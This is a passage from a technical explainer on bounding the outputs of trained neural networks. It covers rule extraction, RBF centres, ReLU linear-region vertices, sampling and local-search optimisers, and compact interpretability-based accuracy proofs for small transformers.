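For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had ten tests on average, against 155 for C4.5.

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture, but its trees are not guaranteed to match the network. With the settings in these experiments, it stops splitting a branch once its samples give statistical confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. The remaining inputs may include the one that produces an extreme output. A tree can suggest where to look for high or low outputs, but any range built from its queries is an inner estimate, which may be narrower than the true range.

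### Where unit-by-unit rules break down

Rules for separate units are accurate only if hidden units are nearly binary. Suppose three hidden units each output 0.6, and each has a weight of 4 into an output unit with a threshold of 9. If the rules treat all three as fully on, the sum is 12 and the output unit is counted as on. The real sum is 7.2, so the output unit is actually off. Towell and Shavlik reduce this problem by making the sigmoid steeper when they retrain the thresholds, but that also changes the network. Craven points out that hidden units in ordinary networks often use intermediate values.

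The rules are also hard to interpret unless each hidden unit has its own meaning. Towell and Shavlik's units take their names from the biological rules, and the method assumes that training does not change what the units represent. Craven explains that in an ordinary network several units often represent one concept together, so a rule for one unit may not describe a recognisable concept. The number of rules also grows with the size of the network, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

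Depth adds to the difficulty. Zilke found in a 2015 thesis that most earlier work dealt with a single hidden layer. The thesis introduces DeepRED, an algorithm that uses C4.5 to extract rules for each layer in turn and then merges them.

Even with perfect rules for binary units, finding an input that satisfies them can be hard, because "at least 1 of 3" is a 3-SAT clause and several such rules together can encode a whole formula. TREPAN does not let two tests on the same path both offer alternatives that involve the same feature, because generating an input that passes both could require solving a difficult satisfiability problem.

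## Candidate points from hidden units and linear regions

Counting saves work only if many inputs are interchangeable. If they are not, an analyst can still use the weights to choose a short list of candidate points to run through the network. These are inputs where the network's structure suggests or proves that the output is extreme.

### Hidden units with centres

In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit has a centre, a point in the input space learned during training. The unit's output is highest when the input equals the centre and falls as the distance d between them grows, for example as exp(−d²). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so each unit adds a hill around its centre if its weight is positive and a hollow if its weight is negative. The centres are therefore natural places to look for extreme outputs.

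In *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, Främling and Graillot (1995) presented a network called INKA for decisions that weigh many criteria, such as where to put a facility that affects the environment. They state that INKA's properties make explanations easier to extract from it than from most other networks. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* (Främling, 2020) describes INKA ("Interpolating, Normalising and Kernel Allocating") as a radial basis function network. Far from the data, its output tends towards the average output value, so unusual inputs are less likely to produce absurdly extreme outputs.

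Främling noted that an older network with stored centres reaches its extreme outputs at or near those centres. That makes the centres good candidates, but it does not prove that the extremes lie exactly there. Främling reports using a model-specific sampling method in a 1996 thesis, but the later iris experiments with INKA used random samples.

### Thirty candidates instead of ten million

Training can place a centre anywhere, so it is usually not a legal discrete input. The analyst moves it to the nearest legal one. With one-hot coding, this means giving each input the value with the largest entry in the centre. For example, a centre with entries (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for red, green and blue becomes green. For a single unit, this gives the exact maximum over legal inputs, because the squared distance is a sum of one term per input, and each term can be minimised separately.

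A network with 30 hidden units and ten inputs that each take five values has at most 30 such candidates, compared with 9,765,625 input combinations. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, running all the candidates takes at most 0.3 seconds, while running all the combinations takes about 27 hours.

The candidates give only an inner estimate, because neighbouring hills add up. With one continuous input, take

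y = exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²).

The output is about 1.37 at each centre, 0 and 1, but about 1.56 midway between them. Following the gradient uphill from either centre leads to the midpoint. If the centres were 3 apart instead of 1, each hill would add only about 0.0001 at the other's centre, and the centres would be almost exactly at the maxima. The centres are poor candidates for the minimum if all the output weights are positive, because the lowest outputs then lie as far as possible from them.

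Overlapping hills can also make the search over discrete inputs miss the maximum. Suppose a network has four binary inputs and four units with output weights of 1, and each unit's centre has a different input equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. All four centres are legal inputs, and the output at each is about 1.41. The true maximum is about 1.47, with every input at 0. Testing every single-input change to each candidate would find it. For the network with ten five-valued inputs, each candidate has 40 such changes, so the total rises from 30 runs to at most 1,230.

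### Bounds from normalised units

Some radial basis function networks divide each hidden unit's output by the sum of them all. If the units output h1, h2 and so on, and their output weights are v1, v2 and so on, the network computes

y = (v1·h1 + v2·h2 + …) / (h1 + h2 + …).

The hidden outputs are positive, so y is a weighted average of the output weights and always lies between the smallest and largest of them. This outer bound holds for every input, discrete or continuous, and the analyst can read it directly from the weights.

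The bound is close to the true range if the network has inputs at which one unit dominates the others. It is not close, for example, when the network has two units with centres at 0 and 1, output weights of 0 and 1, and h = 1/(1 + d²), and x can be any real number.

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Smallest and largest output weight | [0, 1] |
| True range | [0.276, 0.724] |
| Running the network at both centres | [0.333, 0.667] |

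The extremes lie near the centres but not at them. The maximum is at x = 1.618, a little beyond the second centre, where the first unit has faded more than the second. Further out, the two units become almost equal and the output approaches 0.5, the average of the weights. Främling describes this behaviour for INKA.

A different hill shape changes where the extremes are. With h = exp(−d²), the same network computes 1/(1 + e^(1 − 2x)), which keeps rising towards 1 as x grows. Its maximum over a finite interval that contains both centres is therefore at the upper end of the interval, so the list of candidates should also include the limits of the inputs.

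Normalising does not keep a network's output between 0 and 1 if its output weights lie outside that interval. In Främling's iris test, the published contextual importance and utility values imply that the "probability" of Virginica reached about 1.15 and that of Versicolor fell to about −0.16. Främling interprets a contextual importance above 1 as a sign that the model overshoots somewhere in the input space. If the network computes a plain weighted average, some of its output weights must lie outside 0 to 1, and inspecting them would have revealed the risk without sampling any inputs.

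### Why a ReLU network's extremes lie at vertices

ReLU units have no centres, but their on/off boundaries provide candidates with a guarantee. Let X be a bounded polytope, meaning a region with finitely many flat faces, such as a box. A ReLU network's maximum and minimum over X always occur at vertices, or corners, of its linear regions. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose an on/off state for every unit. Each unit's input is then a linear function of x, so the points of X that fit this choice satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They form a smaller polytope, unless no point fits.
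2. The network is linear on this polytope. Every point in it is a weighted average of its vertices, so the output there is the same weighted average of the outputs at the vertices. It cannot exceed the highest of them or fall below the lowest.
3. There are finitely many on/off patterns, and their polytopes together cover X. The highest output at any vertex is therefore the maximum over X, and the lowest is the minimum.

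In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the two boundaries are the diagonals of the square. They divide it into four triangles, whose vertices are the four corners and the origin. The output is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other three points, so five runs prove that the output range is [0, 2].

The corners of the box are not always enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, use a small network with four hidden units that predicts whether an insect could live at a given place. It predicts "habitable" when its second output exceeds its first. For places at sea level, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 3, one unit is always off and the difference between the outputs is

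D = 3·ReLU(1 − x1 + x2/4) + ReLU(x1 + x2/2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1) − 1.

The boundaries of the other three units divide the square into six linear regions with 11 vertices.

| Vertices | Values of D |
|---|---|
| Corners: (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | 2, 1, 0.75, −1.5 |
| On the edges: (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1), (0, 2), (1.75, 3) | −1, 2.75, 1.5, 1.5, −2.75 |
| Inside: (0.5, 1), (1.25, 1) | 1.25, −0.25 |

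The exact range is [−2.75, 2.75]. The corners alone would have given [−1.5, 2].

### How the number of vertices grows

Listing every vertex is practical when few inputs vary. If only one numerical input varies and the network has one hidden layer of h units, each unit switches at most once along the line, so the candidates are the two ends and at most h switching points. A network with 100 hidden units needs at most 102 runs to compute the exact output range as one feature varies, which is the range contextual importance requires. In the running example with x1 held at 0, both units switch at x2 = 0. The candidates −1, 0 and 1 give outputs of 1, 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0, which was missed when only the end values were checked.

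In a deeper network, an analyst can follow the line from one switching point to the next, each time calculating how far the input can move before another unit switches. The number of switching points can grow quickly with depth, which fits the earlier result that finding the range can be hard even with a single input.

Computing every linear region is also manageable when two inputs vary. Sotoudeh and Thakur do this over two-dimensional slices of the input space. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it took seconds and gave an exact map of the network's advice for each position of another aircraft. They also use the regions' vertices to repair networks, checking a desired change at finitely many vertices instead of infinitely many points in a region. They compare this to linear programming.

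The number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of inputs. For one hidden layer of h units and a box with d inputs, each vertex lies where d of the h + 2d boundaries meet, so there are at most as many vertices as ways to choose d items from h + 2d. With 100 units, that limit is 5,356 for two inputs and about 1.2 × 10^14 for ten. The box alone has 2^d corners.

A linear program avoids part of this computation, because it finds the best vertex of a region without listing the region's other vertices. The number of regions is still a problem, but in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Cai and Serra (2024) conjecture that the search is smaller and simpler than the worst case suggests. They cite earlier research which found that networks with typical weights have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, and that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions.

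### Sampling regions instead of points

Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, combine random sampling with the vertex result:

1. Draw a random input and run the network to find which units are on.
2. Fix those states and solve a linear program for the highest output in that linear region.
3. Repeat, and keep the best result.

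This method finds the maximum if a sample lands anywhere in a region that contains it, while plain sampling needs a sample close to the maximum itself. In the running example, three of the four triangles have a corner where the output is 2, so a single sample finds the exact maximum 75% of the time.

The method eventually finds the maximum, but the regions that contain it can fill a tiny share of the input space. For example, if a network computes ReLU(x1 + … + x50 − 49) and each input ranges from 0 to 1, the unit is on in about 3 × 10^−65 of that space.

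Perakis and Tsiourvas also give a formula for the number of samples needed to come within ε of the maximum with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε^(−1/γ).

The parameter γ describes how the sampled regions' highest outputs are distributed near the maximum. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 30,000 samples if γ is −1/2 and 300 million if it is −1/4. The formula assumes a smooth distribution, but a network has only finitely many regions and therefore finitely many regional maxima. Perakis and Tsiourvas found that smooth distributions closely fit the values they sampled, but a good fit to common values is weak evidence about whether a rare region has a much higher output.

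Their second method adds a local search. The best vertex of a region often lies on the boundary of several other regions, where some units have an input of exactly 0. A mixed-integer solver chooses the states of those units while all the others stay fixed, so it searches every region that touches the vertex. The method then moves to the best point found and repeats until it finds no improvement. The search can escape flat regions. In the running example, each vertex of the triangle where both units are off also belongs to a region where the output reaches 2.

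Perakis and Tsiourvas tested both methods on networks with random weights and inputs between 0 and 1. Each method had one hour. The table gives the highest output found in networks with two layers of 100 units. The last column is the best result from four ways of writing the whole network as a mixed-integer program.

| Inputs | One linear program per sample | With local search | Best mixed-integer program |
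|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100 | 1.463 | 1.846 | 1.769 |
| 500 | 3.858 | 5.034 | 4.771 |
| 1,000 | 6.179 | 7.495 | 6.086 |

Local search found the highest output at every size, although the solver matched it on the smallest networks. Without local search, region sampling beat the best mixed-integer result only at 1,000 inputs. The true maximum is unknown for the larger networks, so these figures compare inner estimates with each other.

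A good candidate can also help branch and bound as a starting point. Perakis and Tsiourvas started the solver from the best of 1,000 sampled points. On the two-layer networks, this raised the simplest formulation's result by 4% on average. It also gave a solution in all five tests where a formulation had previously found none within the hour.

### Walking between regions

The mixed-integer step becomes slow when many units have an input of 0 at the same vertex. Tong and colleagues replace it with another linear program:

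1. Find the best point in the current linear region.
2. If it improves the output, continue slightly past it in the same direction, by 1% of the distance just covered.
3. Correct any input that has left its limits, and repeat from the new region until the output stops improving.

If the extra step is too long, the search can jump over a small region, and if it is too short, rounding can leave the search where it was.

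To choose starting points, the method solves a linear relaxation of the whole network, in which units can be partly on. It then forces one unit after another into the opposite of its current state and starts a new search from each resulting input. It is most likely to choose the units whose partial state differs most from their actual state.

Both local searches can stop at a point that is only locally best. In the insect network, the regions on the right of the square fill 54% of it. From any start there, a search for the highest D reaches (3, 1), where D is 1.5. D has the same maximum in every region touching that point, so both searches stop, even though D is 2.75 at (0, 1). Five random starts all fall in that part of the square about 5% of the time.

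On 90 random networks, with one hour for each, the linear-programming walk found an output at least 1% higher than the method of Perakis and Tsiourvas in 64% of cases, and at least 1% lower in 12%. Much of the difference came from speed. With 100 inputs and two layers of 500 units, the walk completed about 25 searches in the hour, while the older method completed one. With ten inputs and one layer of 100 units, they completed similar numbers of searches, 2,882 and 2,562. Compared with the commercial solver Gurobi, the walk found an output at least 1% higher in 55% of cases and at least 1% lower in 12%.

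Tong and colleagues also ran one test on a trained network, a digit classifier with two layers of 500 units and 97% accuracy. For each of 50 images, they searched for the small change to the pixels that would most raise a wrong digit's score relative to the predicted digit's score. The walk did better than Gurobi on 68% of the images and worse on 30%. On 10% of the images, the walk found a change that altered the classifier's answer and Gurobi did not.

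Even linear programs become slow in very large networks. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead use gradient steps, each about as much work as running the network. After each step, the method moves the input back to the nearest point in the allowed set. If progress stalls, it restarts from a slightly altered copy of the best input so far. A second version estimates the distance to the next linear region and lengthens steps that would cross too few region boundaries. The longer steps help in deep networks, whose gradients were very small in these tests.

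Tong and colleagues compared the methods in two-hour runs on 720 random networks with up to 1,000 inputs and eight layers of 10,000 units. The linear-programming walk did best on the smallest and shallowest networks, while the gradient methods did better on large ones. The second version had a clear advantage with six or eight layers but did worse than the first with two. Longer runs favoured the linear-programming walk because its steps are slower but improve the result more.

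The gradient methods also benefited from tuning that did not count toward the time limit. For each network size, the researchers tried 45 settings on five other networks for five minutes each, which adds up to almost 19 hours per method. An analyst with a single network to examine would have to include that time or accept less carefully chosen settings.

All these comparisons except the one on the digit classifier used untrained networks. The 2025 paper argues that results from random networks are more representative because these networks represent a wider variety of functions. But training can change how the regions are arranged, so the rankings may not hold for trained networks.

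### Vertices that are not legal inputs

The vertex result assumes continuous inputs, and so do all the tests of these searches. With discrete inputs, the best vertex may represent nothing. Take

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Over the interval from 0 to 1, the output has a maximum of 0.5, at x = 0.5. If x can only be 0 or 1, the output is always 0, and 0.5 is a valid but loose upper limit.

Moving the vertex to the nearest legal input, as with the centres, can choose the wrong one. The function

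y = 0.3 + x − 3.25·ReLU(x − 0.6)

peaks at x = 0.6, which rounds to 1, where the output is 0. The better legal input is 0, with an output of 0.3. The gradient at 0 is misleading too, since it is positive and suggests moving to 1.

With one-hot coding, the smallest polytope containing the k legal codes has exactly those codes as its vertices, so if the network is linear over the whole polytope, every candidate is a real category. Each ReLU boundary that cuts through the polytope adds vertices that mix categories, such as half red and half green. Requiring whole-number inputs within each region excludes these mixtures, but it turns the linear program into an integer program, which can be hard to solve even for a single region.

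If a network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and no negative output weights, its output along any straight line never bends downwards. The highest output on a line segment is therefore at one of the ends, so the maximum over a box is always at a corner. When the inputs are binary, every corner is legal, so the maximum is legal too. One linear program finds the minimum over the box, but that minimum can lie at fractional inputs.

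Even then, finding the right corner can be hard. Suppose the inputs represent people, some pairs of whom know each other, and each person joins group 0 or group 1. For every such pair i and j, the network adds

ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi),

which is 1 if the two people are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same one. The maximum output is the largest number of acquainted pairs that any division into two groups can separate. With three people who all know each other, it is 2. For larger groups, this is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The vertex result guarantees that the answer is a legal input, but 50 people still give about 1.1 × 10^15 corners to choose from.

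## Restricting token sequences by what a transformer has learned

When inputs are discrete, the vertices of a ReLU network's linear regions may not be legal inputs. In one simple kind of transformer, the candidate points are always real token sequences. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses these points to prove how often such a transformer gives the right answer. These proofs need far less computation than testing every input because they rely on an explanation of how the network works.

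Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each number is one token, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This is few enough to test them all and measure how far the accuracy guaranteed by a proof that uses less computation falls below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or about 2.3% of the inputs. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly and made about 13,400 errors each.

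A network gives each number from 0 to 63 a score and outputs the highest-scoring one. A wrong answer's lead is its score minus the right answer's score. The network is right if every lead is below zero. Proving this for every sequence in a set is an output range problem, like the earlier comparison of two aircraft advisories.

### How the networks find the largest number

The networks have a single attention step and no ReLUs. They produce their answer at the last position, whose token is called the query token. The calculation has four steps:

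1. Compute an attention score a(q, t) from the query token q and the token t at each position, including the last.
2. Apply softmax to turn the four attention scores into weights. The weight of a token t is e^a(q, t) divided by the sum of these terms over all positions.
3. Average the tokens' contributions using these weights. Each token t has a fixed contribution V(t, c) to the score of each answer c.
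4. Add a further contribution that comes straight from the query token and bypasses the attention step. This is called the direct path.

The order of the tokens also has a small effect, because the network adds a learned vector for each position.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and then copy them to the output. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the token, almost regardless of the query, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one below it. In the sequence (10, 40, 43, 12), 43 gets about 98% of the attention weight. A token contributes about 22 more, on average, to its own output score than to another answer's, so 43 gets the highest score by a wide margin.

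Near ties are harder. In (42, 42, 43, 42), 43 gets only about 53% of the weight. Copying is also unreliable for tokens below about 7, but the largest token is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and position have small effects. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Mixed sequences lie between pure ones

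Leaving out position, a short calculation shows why a few sequences can stand for many. Keep the query token and some of the other tokens fixed, and let two positions vary. For a token t, let A_t be e^a(q, t) and let v_t be its contribution to the output being bounded, which can be a score or a lead. Let S be the sum of A_t over the fixed positions, and N the sum of v_t·A_t over them. With tokens x and y in the two free positions, the attention step gives

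f(x, y) = (N + v_x·A_x + v_y·A_y) / (S + A_x + A_y).

If both positions hold x, or both hold y, it gives

f(x, x) = (N + 2·v_x·A_x) / (S + 2·A_x)

f(y, y) = (N + 2·v_y·A_y) / (S + 2·A_y).

Adding the numerators of the last two fractions gives twice the numerator of the first, and the same is true of the denominators. So f(x, y) is a weighted average of f(x, x) and f(y, y), and lies between them. The direct path does not affect this, because it depends only on the query.

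For example, suppose the fixed tokens give N = −80 and S = 9. Let x have v = 12 and A = 2, and let y have v = 4 and A = 1. Then f(x, x) is −2.46, f(y, y) is −6.55, and f(x, y) is −4.33. If the leads f(x, x) and f(y, y) are both negative, f(x, y) must be too.

The argument works for any number of free positions, and it solves the output range problem for a single score. For a given query, the highest and lowest scores each occur when a single token fills all the other positions. With 64 possible tokens, 64 × 64 = 4,096 runs therefore give the exact range, whether the sequence has four tokens or twenty.

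Proving accuracy takes more runs because the right answer depends on the largest number in the sequence. If that number could vary, the worst case would give it no weight, and the proof would certify nothing. Gross and colleagues therefore keep the query and every copy of the largest number in place and vary only the rest. A pure sequence has at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the query and one other token smaller than the largest.

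In the sequence (12, 40, 43, 20), the largest number is 43 and the query is 20, which leaves 12 and 40 as free tokens. The two pure sequences to check are (12, 12, 43, 20) and (40, 40, 43, 20). If every lead is negative for both, every lead is also negative for the original sequence, and the network's output for it is correct.

The order of the tokens also matters, because some positions attract slightly more attention than others. Gross and colleagues prove that only two orders need checking, one with the smaller tokens in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least. Each position also makes its own small contribution to the scores. For this, they assume the worst contribution from any position, regardless of which position actually gets the weight. This step, called pessimising, makes the bound slightly loose but keeps it valid.

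### From 16.8 million inputs to 178,816 cases

A pure case is defined by the largest number, the query, the third token and the number of copies of the third token. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 178,816 pure cases, about 94 times fewer than the number of inputs. With v tokens and sequences of length k, the number of cases grows like k·v³, while the number of inputs is v^k.

The proof uses these checks to count correct sequences. Suppose the largest number is 43, the query is 20, and two other positions hold smaller numbers. There are 43 × 43 ways to choose those numbers and three places to put the 43, which makes 5,547 sequences. Checking 43 possible third tokens can certify all of these sequences. If the check fails only for 42, the proof still certifies the 3 × 42 × 42 = 5,292 sequences that don't contain 42. It counts the other 255 as wrong, although the network may answer many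 of them correctly.

Such losses reduce the certified accuracy to 95.31% on average, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%. Gross and colleagues also applied the proof to networks trained on longer sequences.

| Numbers in the sequence | Possible inputs | Pure cases | Certified accuracy | Estimated true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 266,176 | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 702,976 | 91.4% | 99.9% |
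| 20 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 1,576,576 | 88.4% | 99.5% |

Each of these proofs took less than two minutes. Gross and colleagues estimate that testing every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. They therefore estimated the true accuracies in the last column by sampling.

The certified accuracy is valid for any network with this architecture, though it will be low if the explanation of what the network has learned is wrong. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to later work.

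### Reducing the cost below cubic

With a vocabulary of v = 64 tokens, there are only v³ = 262,144 sequences of three tokens, but with a language model's vocabulary of 50,000, there are over 10^14. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that don't go through every three-token sequence. These proofs have to make more worst-case assumptions.

The first way to reduce the number of cases is to stop distinguishing between small tokens. The researchers choose a gap g and consider only sequences in which all the other numbers are at least g below the largest. Instead of checking each of these smaller numbers, the proof combines the most attention that any of them could receive with the most that any of them could add to a wrong answer's lead, even if no single token does both. This leaves at most 6,301 cases, down from 178,816.

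The learned algorithm makes this reasonable. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, a smaller token can typically favour a wrong answer by up to about 43, scaled by its weight relative to the largest number's. A token one below the largest has about a third of the largest number's weight, so its effect is about 13. The effect falls to 1.1 at three below and 0.3 at four below. The largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7, so the exact value of a token three or more below it hardly matters. The proof typically needs a gap of between 1 and 5. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong, which gives up about 6.9% of all sequences for this network.

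The second saving comes from bounding parts of the calculation separately. A wrong answer's lead includes one term from the direct path, which depends on the query and the answer, and another from the attention step, which depends on the answer and the largest number. Taking the worst value of each term on its own avoids checking every combination of the three variables, but the two worst values may belong to different answers.

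The "mean+diff" trick recovers most of this loss. Consider a case with two wrong answers, B and C, and two possible queries:

| Wrong answer | Direct path, first query | Direct path, second query | Average | Attention step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | −8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The true leads are −3 and −5 for B and −3 for C, so the highest is −3 and the network is right. Bounding the terms separately gives 5 from the direct path and −4 from the attention step, for a total of +1. This fails to prove that the network is right. The trick instead uses the average over queries:

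1. Add each answer's average to its attention term. This gives −4 for B and −3 for C, so the highest is −3.
2. Find the most that any direct-path value exceeds its answer's average. This is 5 − 4 = 1.
3. Add the two results. The bound is −2, which is enough for the proof.

The trick works well when the direct path varies a lot between answers but little between queries, as it roughly does in the trained networks. With 64 values for each of the three variables, its main steps take about 12,000 additions and subtractions instead of 262,144. Without the trick, the average certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

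The third saving comes from simplifying the table of attention scores, which has one row per query and one column per token. The network stores this table as a product of four matrices. Since the scores depend little on the query, the table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is almost exactly a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. A rank-one table of this size can be described with 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables, ordered by size. For the attention scores, the first had an average size of about 7,800 and the second about 13. The proof can therefore calculate with the first table and bound the effect of the rest. It can treat the direct path in a similar way.

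### What each proof costs

Gross and colleagues ran 102 variants of their proofs on all 151 networks. The table gives averages for some of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check every pure case | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: pessimise over small tokens | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
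| Also approximate the direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention error | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points and takes about four million times fewer operations than testing every input. It has 94 times fewer cases, but that explains only a small part of the reduction in operations. It also does much less work per case, because it calculates the tables of attention scores and contributions once and then looks up the entries.

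For 64 tokens, the cubic proof is the next best choice in the table after testing every input. It takes about 34 million operations, which any computer can do almost instantly, so there is little reason to lose another 25 points to save most of them. The later approximations save no operations at this size, but they matter for larger vocabularies because their operation counts grow more slowly. Even then, every proof still does the lengthy computation of multiplying out the table of contributions V in full, because Gross and colleagues found no quick way to bound it.

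The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as rank one, certified accuracy was generally higher for networks whose scores were closer to rank one. One could therefore use the bound to measure how completely an explanation describes a network, although a low bound may also mean that researchers have not found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

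### Why small errors produce useless bounds

The last row of the table shows the effect of bounding many small errors in a proof without calculating how they combine. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the leading rank-one parts of each matrix, leaving four matrices that look like random noise. The product of these is the unexplained part of the attention scores.

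In the most closely studied network, this part is harmless. Its entries differ by at most 1.85 within any row, while moving up one token changes the attention score by about 7 on the same scale. But computing the 1.85 figure requires multiplying the matrices, the step that the proofs that use the least compute are meant to avoid. The table compares several bounds on the same quantity.

| Method | Bound on the difference | Equivalent steps between tokens |
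|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Bound row differences without the full product | 7.94 | 1 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | about 390 |

A bound of 97 allows for an error large enough to mask a difference of 14 between two numbers. Only about 40% of inputs have every smaller number at least 14 below the largest, so the certified accuracy cannot be much higher than that. A bound of 2,732 is useless because the largest possible difference between two numbers is 63.

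Like interval propagation, this bound is loose because it ignores signs that would let terms cancel. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms, so if their signs are unrelated, ignoring them typically makes the bound about √32, or 5.7, times too large. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, so the final bound can be about 5.7³, or 180, times too large.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, except that they look random. If so, understanding the network better would not help, and only the full calculation would show that the errors are small. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case estimates, which treat unexplained errors as independent unless there is evidence that they are related. For the matrices above, this would give a realistic estimate of the error. But the result would no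 longer be an outer bound, and it could miss a rare input for which the errors add up. The methods described earlier for estimating the probability of rare outputs have the same limitation.

### Modular addition as a sum of rectangles

The networks above have no hidden layer of ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses small transformers with 512 ReLUs that add two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59. The attention weights are fixed, so the ReLU layer is the only difficult part.

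Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves. Yip and colleagues found that the units fall into groups, each with one main whole-number frequency f. Apart from scaling, the input to unit i is close to cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ_i), and the unit's weight into the score for answer c is close to cos(ωc + 2φ_i), where ω = 2πf/59. The phase φ_i differs between units, and its doubling in the second expression is essential.

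The phases are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the units in a group approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and the unit's phase determines which point on the curve sets the rectangle's height.

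This makes it possible to bound the error for all inputs at once. Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear and easy to handle exactly. For the |x|/2 term, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. Within a rectangle, the curve therefore differs from the measured height by at most twice the distance from the point of measurement. The bound is the sum of these maximum differences, plus a term for phases that are not exactly doubled. The computation grows in proportion to the number of units, not the number of input pairs.

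In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error bounds for the four main frequencies were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. Bounds below 100% are somewhat informative, but these were more than ten times the actual errors, which were only 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no efficient way to calculate by how much.

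They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each relevant unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and for 295 of those the actual errors were below 10%. The median bound for the 295 was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple bound that does not use the explanation.

The bounds cover only each unit's main wave, so they do not certify the network's accuracy. The units also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which helps keep the correct answer's score highest when cos(ω(a − b)/2) is close to 0 and the main signal fades. These networks have only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so testing every pair is still the easiest way to find their exact output range.

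### Combining permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtain a guarantee on accuracy for a related task. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, take two permutations (reorderings of a list) as input, and output the result of applying both. A list of five items has 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

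Two earlier studies explained how such networks work in different ways, and Wu and colleagues propose a third explanation that combines parts of both. They find that the score for an answer z, given inputs x and y, is approximately a function of x⁻¹·z·y⁻¹ alone, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the correct answer, this combination leaves the list unchanged. If the pattern held exactly, the scores for one pair of inputs would determine the scores for all 14,400 pairs.

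A real network follows the pattern only approximately, so the proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Find a lower limit on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer.
3. Find an upper limit on the difference between the real and the idealised scores.

For example, if the idealised margin is at least 5 and no score differs by more than 2 between the two networks, the real margin is at least 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the real network is right. As with the proofs of Gross and colleagues, a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false.

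The method certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It was three times as fast as testing every pair, a far smaller speedup than the cubic proof achieved for the largest-number task. Using only the earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues could not obtain an informative bound that took less computation than testing every pair. This is a concrete reason to prefer the new explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this dispute when recommending compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, though Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

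### Building proofs automatically

For each of these proofs, researchers had to work out the network's algorithm by hand and then design the proof around it. This is practical for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but not for one that writes text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically.

The method starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct a model's hidden-unit vectors at many layers. If the reconstruction were perfect, an analyst could follow the features through the model instead of the full vectors.

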